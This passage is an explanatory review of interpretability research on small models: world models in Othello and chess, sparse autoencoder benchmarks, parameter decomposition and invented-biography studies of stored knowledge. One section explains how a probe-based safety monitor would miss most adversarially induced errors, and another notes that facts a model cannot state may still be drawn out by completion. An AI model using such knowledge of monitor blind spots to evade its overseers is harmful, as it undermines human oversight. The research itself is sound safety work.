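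Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear mapping that aligns one model's activations with another's, instead of training probes. After alignment, the similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. This is doubtful, because two models that read the same moves could have similar activations without either representing a board. The compared models had also each trained on only 20,000 synthetic games, and with so little data they predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The study shows that the high rate of legal moves is easy to reproduce in other models, but it adds little evidence that they represent the board.

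### Testing whether histories lead to the same place

Vafa and colleagues approached the question from the model's behaviour, with no probes. They treat a game as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and they build on a theorem by the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode. It implies that for any two different states there is some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. In the Connect Four example, that continuation is five discs in column 4. A test of single moves misses such differences, so they designed two tests that use longer continuations:

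- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model separates correctly, and precision is the share of the model's own separations that are real.

In these tests, a model "allows" a move if it gives the move a probability above 1%. The compression test is strict, because a pair of histories fails if there is a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations.

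They applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to new models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets.

| Training data | Legal next step | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
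| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, human games | 94.8% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Manhattan results show that the older methods can miss a model's failures. The model trained on shortest routes almost always proposed a street that exists, and a linear probe identified its current intersection correctly 91% of the time. But the model usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of its turns with other valid ones, it almost never completed a valid route.

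Vafa and colleagues conclude, however, that the original Othello-GPT trained on random games does recover the true structure of Othello, while the one trained on human games does not. When they replaced a tenth of each model's moves with random legal ones, the model trained on random games still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the model trained on human games.

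For the human games, the detours are better evidence than the compression score of zero. Two move orders that lead to the same position can still reveal different things about the players. A model that estimates skill, as Karvonen's does, can reasonably predict different moves after each, so some legal but weak moves will exceed the 1% threshold after only one of them. Estimating skill doesn't justify predicting illegal moves after a detour. Random games also cover far more kinds of positions than expert games do, as random walks do with streets, so Othello-GPT, which was trained on random games, is a favourable case. Its success on a synthetic corpus is weak evidence about models trained on human choices.

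### What carries over to a new task

A model may need only part of the board to predict legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in how models generalize after fine-tuning. Their inductive-bias probe assigns each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, then fine-tunes a trained model on 100 move sequences labelled according to the boards they lead to. After repeating this many times with new labels, they compare the model's answers on other sequences. If the model generalizes by board, sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and those that lead to different boards should often get different answers. The probe scores each of these tendencies from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1.

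Vafa and colleagues found that a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The second score was 0.63 when the two boards had different legal moves, but only 0.46 when they had the same legal moves. Four other types of network showed the same gap. The models therefore tend to group positions by their legal next moves.

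Vafa and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models to output the whole board. Even when a model's board was wrong, the legal moves on it often matched those on the true board. For example, if a row of Othello is "mine, yours, yours, empty", the current player can move to the empty square. If a model mistakes the second disc for "mine", that move is still legal. They connect their findings to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis posted on LessWrong by Karvonen and others, which found a collection of separate rules of thumb inside the model instead of one coherent calculation.

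The scores call for caution for two reasons. An untrained transformer, which cannot have had a representation of the board to generalize from, scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the two measures, at least as well as the trained one. The test sequences were also narrow, since all of them were reorderings of the same ten opening moves.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the transformer represents more about the board than which moves are legal. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had not first been trained on games. The count of discs does not determine which moves are legal, so a model that had kept only the set of legal moves should have gained much less from its training on games.

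### Playing to force a mistake

Average error rates can hide rare positions in which a model fails. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such positions in chess. They call a model sound if its prediction is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, on random games and on good ones, and wrote programs that played white against them. The most effective program chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

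None of the models was sound. Those trained on the largest collections made legal moves on 99.75% to 99.98% of ordinary test positions, but this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on ten million random games with the usual next-token objective. Against the equivalent model trained on 16 million Lichess games, it succeeded in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The Lichess model's apparent reliability therefore depended partly on positions being similar to those in games people play.

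Soundness is a very demanding standard, because one illegal move in a whole game counts as a failure. A model that is right on 99.9% of moves would complete only about 90% of 100-move games without an illegal move, even with no opponent trying to induce one. Othello-GPT, with its 0.01% error rate, is not sound either. Still, some of the failures suggest that the models rely on something other than a stable representation of the board. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many of the models became very unreliable just beyond that length, even though the rules of chess stay the same.

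Balogh and Jelasity also question whether models use the boards that probes find at all when choosing moves. One of their programs picked moves that would make the probe's board as wrong as possible, and it was often a weak opponent. When it forced an illegal move from the standard Lichess model, that move would have been legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the move was illegal on the probe's board too, but the model still predicted it. Training a model to represent the board alongside its usual task barely improved its play.

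This may only seem to contradict Karvonen's edits, because the two studies looked at different parts of the model. Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes to the last layer. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his eight-layer model, editing the fifth gave 85.5% legal moves, while editing the last gave only 42.5%, barely above the 41% with no edit. The model probably no longer uses its representation of the board by the last layer, even though a probe can still read it there. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that a probe can accurately read information that doesn't affect the model's output, but weaker evidence that the board representation has no role in earlier layers.

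### Reading a model's beliefs

The case for a world model is strongest for the original Othello-GPT, which passes the behavioural tests and whose predicted moves change as the rules require when its internal board is edited. Most of the evidence against a world model concerns other models, or whether a model uses its board consistently. This evidence does not show that the board is absent, because a model can represent a board and rely on it for many predictions while using shortcuts for others.

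This matters for AI safety because developers want to check what a model treats as true without relying on what it writes. A board position is about the simplest case of such a belief, and researchers can misread even that in several ways. The linear probes for black and white failed because the researchers had chosen categories that suited people. Nanda and colleagues conclude more generally that an interpreter can project human preconceptions onto a model. For instance, a failed probe for "the user is lying" might mean only that the model categorizes the situation differently.

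A successful probe can also mislead. A safety monitor that read the board from the last layer of one of the 2026 chess models, and raised an alarm whenever that board was wrong, would have missed most of the illegal moves that Balogh and Jelasity's board-confusing program induced in the models trained on the largest collections of games. A monitor has to read information that the model is using at that moment. Researchers usually test whether the model is using it by editing the information and checking that the output changes as it should.

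In Othello, a program can list exactly which moves should follow from an edited board. The same test is much harder to score in ordinary language, because no program can list everything a model should write if it believed a user was lying. Board models are more useful for finding out which methods of reading and editing can be trusted. Researchers also use them to score sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features.

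## Testing interpretability tools where the answer is known

If a tool labels a direction in a commercial model's activations as representing flattery, researchers can check whether the direction is active in flattering texts, but they can't tell whether the label is right because nobody knows the correct explanation. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers instead rank tools by indirect scores and build on whichever tool wins, so an unreliable score can also misdirect later work. With tiny models, researchers can know at least part of the correct answer, for instance from the rules of a game or from how they built the model.

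### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions can overlap because only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation x as a weighted sum:

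x ≈ f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₘ(x) dₘ + b

In Othello-GPT, x is a list of 512 numbers. Each d is a fixed direction, also 512 numbers long, and each f(x) is zero or positive and gives the strength of that feature at this point in the text. The constant b is an offset. The number of features, m, is much larger than 512, but nearly all the f values should be zero for any one x. In the standard version, training minimizes:

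size of the error in the approximation + λ × (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

Raising λ makes fewer features active but worsens the approximation. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so the SAE could find concepts that nobody thought of. But researchers are then left with thousands of unlabelled directions and no direct way to tell whether the model itself uses them.

### Scoring SAEs against the board

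Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used the Othello and chess models from the earlier work as a test. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth of the model's eight layers. Then they listed properties of the board that a good SAE might be expected to find:

- For piece positions, the list has 128 entries in Othello (64 squares and two colours) and 768 in chess (64 squares and twelve kinds of piece).
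- For chess strategy, it has fourteen concepts, including check, pins, forks and castling rights. Two of these apply to every square: whether the player can legally move there, and whether the opponent threatens it.

A feature counts as "on" when it exceeds a set fraction of its highest value. Karvonen and colleagues compared features with properties using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a feature is on in 80 positions, 60 of which have a knight on f3, and 100 positions in total have a knight there. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.6. The F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67.

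Their first measure, coverage, takes the F1 score of the best single feature for each property and averages these over the list. Their second, board reconstruction, allows features to work together. On 1,000 games, they found every feature that signalled some property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they marked a property as present whenever any of its features was on, and compared the resulting board with the real one. The best scores for piece positions were:

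| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random parameters | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs found much of the board without any labels, and the low scores on random models show that this depended on what the game models had learned. Reconstruction is higher than coverage because many features represent combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates both pieces but misses most positions that contain only one of them. The linear probes scored higher than the SAEs, but their training used the correct boards as labels.

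Some of these scores are uncertain. A property-by-property breakdown in the same paper gives lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the scoring method for Othello and found that it divides the total by 192 properties, including 64 for empty squares that it never scores. Othello coverage therefore cannot exceed 0.67. If the published coverage of 0.52 has the same flaw, the true average is about 0.78.

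The strategic concepts show why a baseline matters even when the answer is known. The last two columns give coverage, which is the F1 score of the best single feature:

| Chess property | Linear probe | SAE, trained model | SAE, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
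| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The much lower score for forks is better evidence of learning than the 0.96 for the queen. A model that has learned nothing scores almost the same for the queen, because queens tend to disappear as a game goes on. Karvonen and colleagues met the same problem with pieces that had not yet moved. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which has little information about the board, reconstructed the board with a score of 0.52 when they included these pieces and 0.01 when they excluded them.

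Checking the SAEs against the answer key did uncover a difference that the usual measures did not show. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by the number of active features and by how well the game model still predicted moves when the SAE's approximation replaced the model's activations, but the larger SAEs had better board scores.

### Later tests of SAEs

Other researchers have adopted the method. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess model Maia-2, checked its SAEs against 93 labelled chess concepts because approximating the model's activations well does not by itself show that an SAE has captured the structure of chess. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on Othello-GPT. The SAEs had similar numbers of active features, but their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

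Cao and colleagues also tried to use SAEs to detect illegal moves, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. With the raw activations, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best SAE raised this to about 75%, still well below the 94% reached by a linear probe trained on labelled moves.

The most damaging evidence comes from synthetic activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated lists of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They then trained four current types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active. When some directions were common and others rare, as in real models, all four types accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the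 true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Some directions were hard to find because they appeared only a few times in a million samples, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation. When every direction was equally common, one of the other three types recovered just 3 of the 3,200, even though the task was solvable, since the fourth type recovered 99.9%.

The same team then studied real models with two and eight billion parameters. They trained SAEs with some parameters frozen at random values, and one version whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. These did almost as well as normal SAEs on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. The version that stays close to its starting points can still learn from the data, because a direction can have a cosine similarity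 (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with something learned. But tests that barely distinguish partly random SAEs from normal ones cannot establish that an SAE has found a model's real features. The random baseline in the board-game study does not address this problem, because Karvonen and colleagues randomized the game model and not the SAE.

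Chanin found similar weaknesses in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. At some settings, two of its scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. On artificial activations with 16,384 known features, one of these scores tended to be lower for better SAEs. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants more reliably than chance, and four of those measure only the quality of the approximation.

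### A language model with known units

Artificial activations have known features, but they don't come from a model processing text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, sought a compromise by changing the language model itself. They trained five-layer models of width 256 on TinyStories, keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP at every token and setting the rest to zero. They trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven MLP widths and five sparsity levels. The main model has 8,192 neurons per MLP, of which eight are active at each token, and about 22 million parameters in its layers.

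Because so few neurons can be active, each has to specialize. As a test, GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time across 100 neurons, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for those in an ordinary model with equally wide layers.

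Small groups of neurons were also enough to reproduce single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 neurons switched off, it kept 95% of that probability. With only those 11 switched off, the probability fell to a fifth. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 other prompts. In 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. The attention heads stayed in place and are not included in these counts, so the groups do not completely explain the predictions.

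The model's main use is to test other tools. Each MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions, one per active neuron, which matches the assumption behind SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with the right number of features on the output of one MLP and compared it with a transcoder. A transcoder has a similar form but predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it has to approximate the MLP's computation rather than just reconstruct its output. The closest SAE direction to each true direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.71 for the transcoder.

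This transcoder had an advantage because it selected its eight strongest features in the same way as the MLP it was copying. Korznikov and colleagues therefore varied the number of active features and the way they were selected. The transcoder scored higher than the SAE every time, for example 0.66 to 0.38 with four active features. The SAE's poor result can't be blamed on unsuitable data, because the data matched its assumptions exactly. The transcoder's success is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because their MLPs don't keep only the strongest features.

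They also used the sparse model to examine superposition. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse MLP with eight times as many. Each neuron in the copy drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron in the copy mixed sparse neurons related to parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing when a model has too few neurons for its features.

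### Splitting parameters instead of activations

An SAE describes what a model represents but not how its parameters produce it. Parameter decomposition splits the parameters themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced the version that later work on transformers builds on. It writes each matrix of parameters W as a sum of very simple matrices:

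W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the direction v is present in its input and adds that much of the direction u to the output. A second network estimates how important each piece is for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and checks that the model's output stays the same. It also pushes as many importance values as possible towards 0. The random numbers help prevent two pieces from being rated unimportant just because they cancel each other out, since removing only one of them would change the output.

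Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the method to transformers and first tested it on a toy model whose solution they knew. The model has two layers, with one attention head in each and no MLPs. In every sequence, a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. The first layer has to mark the token that comes after the special one, and the second has to find the marked token and copy it to the end.

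The decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six reported matrices needed a single piece each, active mainly at the positions the solution requires. The sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, used 11 because one direction cannot distinguish 128 possible tokens. The important pieces reproduced the model's output almost perfectly, but they matched the first layer's attention much less closely than the second's. Training checked only the final token, so it probably did not constrain attention at irrelevant positions.

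Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf, and found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the pieces linked to one athlete's name made the model much less likely to predict his sport and had little effect on the other sentence. This shows that the pieces matter for these facts but not that they are the correct units, which Christensen and Smith acknowledge are hard to establish even in toy transformers.

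In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to a whole four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They added a search for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. Their decomposition uses almost 10,000 pieces, about 205 of them at each token. With the same number of active pieces, it gave clearly better predictions than transcoders trained in the usual way, but it had no clear lead when all the methods had the same training objective.

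The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the important pieces in place, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12% of its training. A short search for damaging ways to remove supposedly unimportant pieces found removals that changed the output moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a search 16 times as long found removals that changed it drastically (40.2). Some combinations of these pieces therefore matter a lot, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that nobody may ever need to remove them.

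### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Researchers can also test whether looking inside a model helps them predict what it will do in a new situation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 transformers that classify strings of brackets. These models are even smaller than the others in this field, with a width of 64, one to three layers, and about 50,000 parameters per layer.

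A model could reach perfect accuracy on the training data with either of two rules, because each of the million training strings satisfied both or neither. It could accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only those whose brackets were also properly nested. The rules disagree on strings such as "())(()", which has three brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it. Li and colleagues kept 1,000 such strings for testing. Most models clearly followed one rule or the other, but a few one-layer models judged these strings by their first symbol.

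Li and colleagues then used familiar strings to look for attention heads that separated positions where too many brackets had closed from all other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. One-layer models never had such heads and never learned the rule. That alone could have produced the correlation, but the correlation also held among two-layer models and among three-layer models.

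Forcing all the heads to spread their attention evenly made models with one type of these heads worse at applying the nesting rule, as we would expect if the heads carried it out. Surprisingly, models with the other, more common type got better at it, so those heads were a sign of the rule but interfered with it. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so an experimenter who tested the models only on those strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

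A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The training data did not show whether to move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Models with an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary usually moved that verb in new sentences, but disrupting these heads left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged.

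The board-game studies used edits to test whether a model relies on a representation, and that is still the right test for anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour. A reliable sign may be enough to warn that a model will behave badly in unfamiliar conditions. But Li and colleagues established their sign by training hundreds of models and observing them on the unfamiliar inputs, and the developer of a single large model has no such set of models to learn from.

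### Whose features, and how deep

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of board properties reflects their own knowledge of the games and may leave out features that matter to the model. One SAE feature in their chess model was active when a knight stood on e2 or e7. These are two separate properties on the list, so the feature counts as a poor detector of both. But it may be a good detector of a single property defined relative to the player to move, namely that the opponent has a knight on the e-file, one square in front of their back rank. An SAE can therefore score lower because it found the model's concept instead of the researcher's.

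The linear probe results partly answer this objection. A probe recovers piece positions with a score of 0.98, so the activations contain that information, and a complete account of them should make it recoverable in some form. Board reconstruction allows for different forms by accepting features that combine several pieces. For forks, the probe reaches only 0.68, so the chess model may have no simple representation of a fork, and a low SAE score on forks is weak evidence about the SAE's quality. The list is therefore more useful for finding what a tool has missed than for judging the extra features it finds.

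Another reply is to take the units from the model itself. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition does this, because its pieces add up to the model's actual parameters, whereas a transcoder replaces part of the model with a different network. But the researchers still chose to prefer few and simple pieces, and they say they have no reason to think their measures of simplicity are the best ones. The sparse transformer's neurons are real parts of its calculation, but only because its designers constrained it to work that way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

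A separate objection is that small models have only shallow features to find, so a tool that can find a neuron for loud noises may be useless for finding a plan to deceive. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons of their sparse transformer specialize in surface patterns, the states of characters and simple story conventions, and that abstract reasoning is beyond a model of this size. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3.6 million parameters on the same stories and likewise did not expect intricate mechanisms to develop.

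This shallowness limits what a success can show more than what a failure can. The SAE in the sparse transformer did poorly even though it had only simple concepts to find, so those who trust SAEs in larger models need a reason to expect better results under harder conditions. The features may also be shallow partly because the models are small. Across their 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 would not increase the loss if the layers became about 2.3 times as wide. If that holds for larger models, researchers could build sparse ones with more abstract features and repeat the comparison.

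## Invented biographies: storing a fact and being able to use it

People usually find out what a language model knows by asking it questions. This works only if the model can answer using facts it stored during training, an ability researchers call knowledge extraction. A model can reproduce a training text word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about it. To distinguish memorization from extraction, researchers train tiny models on biographies of invented people, so that no test question can have appeared in the training text.

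### A hundred thousand invented people

The standard corpus comes from Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). A program gave each of 100,000 people a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. It drew the first five independently at random, so one doesn't help predict another. The city of work is always where the employer has its headquarters. For each attribute, the program filled in one of about 50 sentence templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and goes on to her childhood in Princeton, her degree in communications and her job at Meta. Her name appears only in the first sentence.

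Allen-Zhu and Li also wrote six questions about each person, one per attribute. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on everyone's biographies. They then fine-tuned it on the questions and answers for half of the people and tested it on the questions about the other half. Fine-tuning can teach the model what the questions mean and how to phrase an answer, but the facts about a test person appear only in that person's biography.

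### Reciting without answering

In the basic corpus, each person has one biography, with its sentences always in the same order. After 540 passes through this corpus, the model predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered nearly every question about the first half of the people, but its average accuracy on the second half was 9.7%. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name. Always answering "New York" would get the city of work right about 14% of the time, so some of the correct answers may be guesses. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

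The results changed when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text. The facts, the model and the training settings stayed the same:

| Biographies per person | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences, shuffled each time | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

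The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about the first half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the second half, even with one biography per person. It first learned the answers to the training questions and later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test.

Only some of the people in the training data need several biographies. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the extra data probably has to resemble the biographies. The web describes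 many people in many ways, which may be why large models can answer questions about less famous people.

Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to answer questions about facts it has stored in a usable form, but it could not make other stored facts usable. An evaluator also cannot conclude from a failed question that the model lacks the information. A model that cannot answer questions about a dangerous procedure may still reproduce the procedure when someone types the opening lines of the document it came from.

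### Where the model attaches a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why training on single biographies failed. They stopped the model just before each of the six facts in a biography and trained a classifier on the last layer's activations to predict all six. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on reworded and shuffled biographies, the probes for all six facts were nearly perfect from the first position, when the input included the person's name but none of the facts.

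When a biography is always repeated word for word, the model can use everything before the employer to predict it. The model can learn that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta, without linking Meta to the name Anya Briar Forger. That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that includes only the name. When the sentences come in a different order each time, only the name always appears before the employer, so the model has to use the name to predict the employer.

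A second kind of probe received only a person's name. Across the corpora, its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on test questions. The probes were allowed a small adjustment to the model's input vectors, so they did slightly more than read the activations. Still, this is better evidence than a single successful probe, because Allen-Zhu and Li changed the training text and found that the location of the facts changed along with the model's answers.

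Even when a model can recall a fact from a person's name, it can have trouble using that fact. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could give almost everyone's birth date and major, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 people to answer whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. It was right 76% of the time on other people, compared with 50% for guessing. When it wrote down the month before answering, accuracy rose to 94%. The gap was larger when the model had to compare two people's majors in an invented ranking. After training on 50,000 people, it was right 54% of the time, or 99.6% if it wrote down the majors first.

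### How many facts fit in a model

A model might also fail to answer because it has no room for the facts. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured that room in bits. Choosing one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a fact with two possible values takes one bit. The biographies have 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two values for a randomly chosen pronoun. The city of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. The attributes of one person therefore contain:

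log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

The model also has to learn which names exist. There are 400 × 400 × 1,000, or 160 million, possible names. Picking out the N real ones takes about log₂(160 million / N) bits per person. A model that knows everything about N people has therefore learned:

bits = N × (47.6 + log₂(160 million / N))

For a model with imperfect knowledge, the calculation subtracts whatever uncertainty remains. It adds up the loss on the tokens of the name and the facts, ignores the rest of the sentence, and divides by ln 2 to convert the loss to bits:

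bits = N × (log₂(160 million) + 47.6 − (loss on name + loss on facts) / ln 2)

A perfect model still has a loss of ln N on names, because it cannot predict which person the next biography will describe. Substituting ln N for the first loss and zero for the second gives the earlier formula. Dividing the number of bits by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to ten million invented people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

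At 2 bits per parameter, the 124-million-parameter model from the question experiments can store 248 million bits, enough for about 4.7 million people. At that corpus size, each person takes 52.7 bits, including about 5.1 for the name. If each fact appears only 100 times, capacity falls to about 1 bit per parameter, enough for about 2.3 million people. The corpus of 100,000 people contains 5.8 million bits, less than 5% of even this lower capacity, so lack of room cannot explain the 9.7%.

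The capacity ratio measures how much a model has stored, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the model can answer questions about those facts. Models trained on one unchanging biography per person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, although facts learned this way are almost impossible to extract by asking questions. Allen-Zhu and Li checked that models trained on varied biographies could, after fine-tuning, answer questions about what they had stored.

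Other text in the training data can reduce a model's capacity for useful facts. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell to a twentieth. With a special token in front of every useful text, it fell only by half, because the model learned to use its capacity for those texts. These experiments also took a lot of compute. Training one 20-layer model on biographies of ten million people took 64 A100s eight and a half days, or about 13,000 GPU-hours.

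The figure of 2 bits depends on what researchers count. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random token strings and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their measure counts anything a model learns that makes the strings more predictable, whereas the biography measure counts only names and facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits using random labels and another family of small transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed commercial models from the facts they know, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits. That range alone would make an estimate of a model's size uncertain by a factor of two.

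### Learning facts and inventing them

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model with 44 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary table, as it learned a similar set of biographies. They tested it on sentence templates it had not yet seen for each person, so it could not score well by reciting. Learning had three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each answer was overall, such as the share of people born in each city.
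2. Its loss then stopped falling for a long time, at the level of an ideal model that knows these shares but nothing about any individual.
3. Finally, it began to learn which facts belonged to which person.

The plateau in the second phase lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the loss barely moved, but the model was learning to attend to a person's name when it had to predict a fact about them. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model from random parameters with attention patterns taken from a model that had already finished the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Without those patterns, an error in predicting Anya's employer changes how the model processes many irrelevant words and does little to improve what it stores under her name.

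The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model could learn where to look from the frequent ones. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why celebrities helped in the earlier experiment. Training on a small group first and then on everyone left the model with more knowledge overall.

In the third phase, as soon as the model began to learn facts about people in its corpus, it also started to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had never read about. Suppose birth cities are spread evenly over 200 cities. The best prediction for an unfamiliar person ignores the name and gives each city a probability of 1/200, for a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. A model that gives one wrong city 90% and divides the rest evenly has a loss of about 7.6.

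The corpus probably encourages this. Every name in it comes with definite facts, so training never includes a name the model should be unsure about. However, the model's confidence was lower on average for people who weren't in the corpus than for people who were. Its confidence therefore gives some information about whether a person was in the corpus, at least across a large group, and developers might be able to train a model to use that information.

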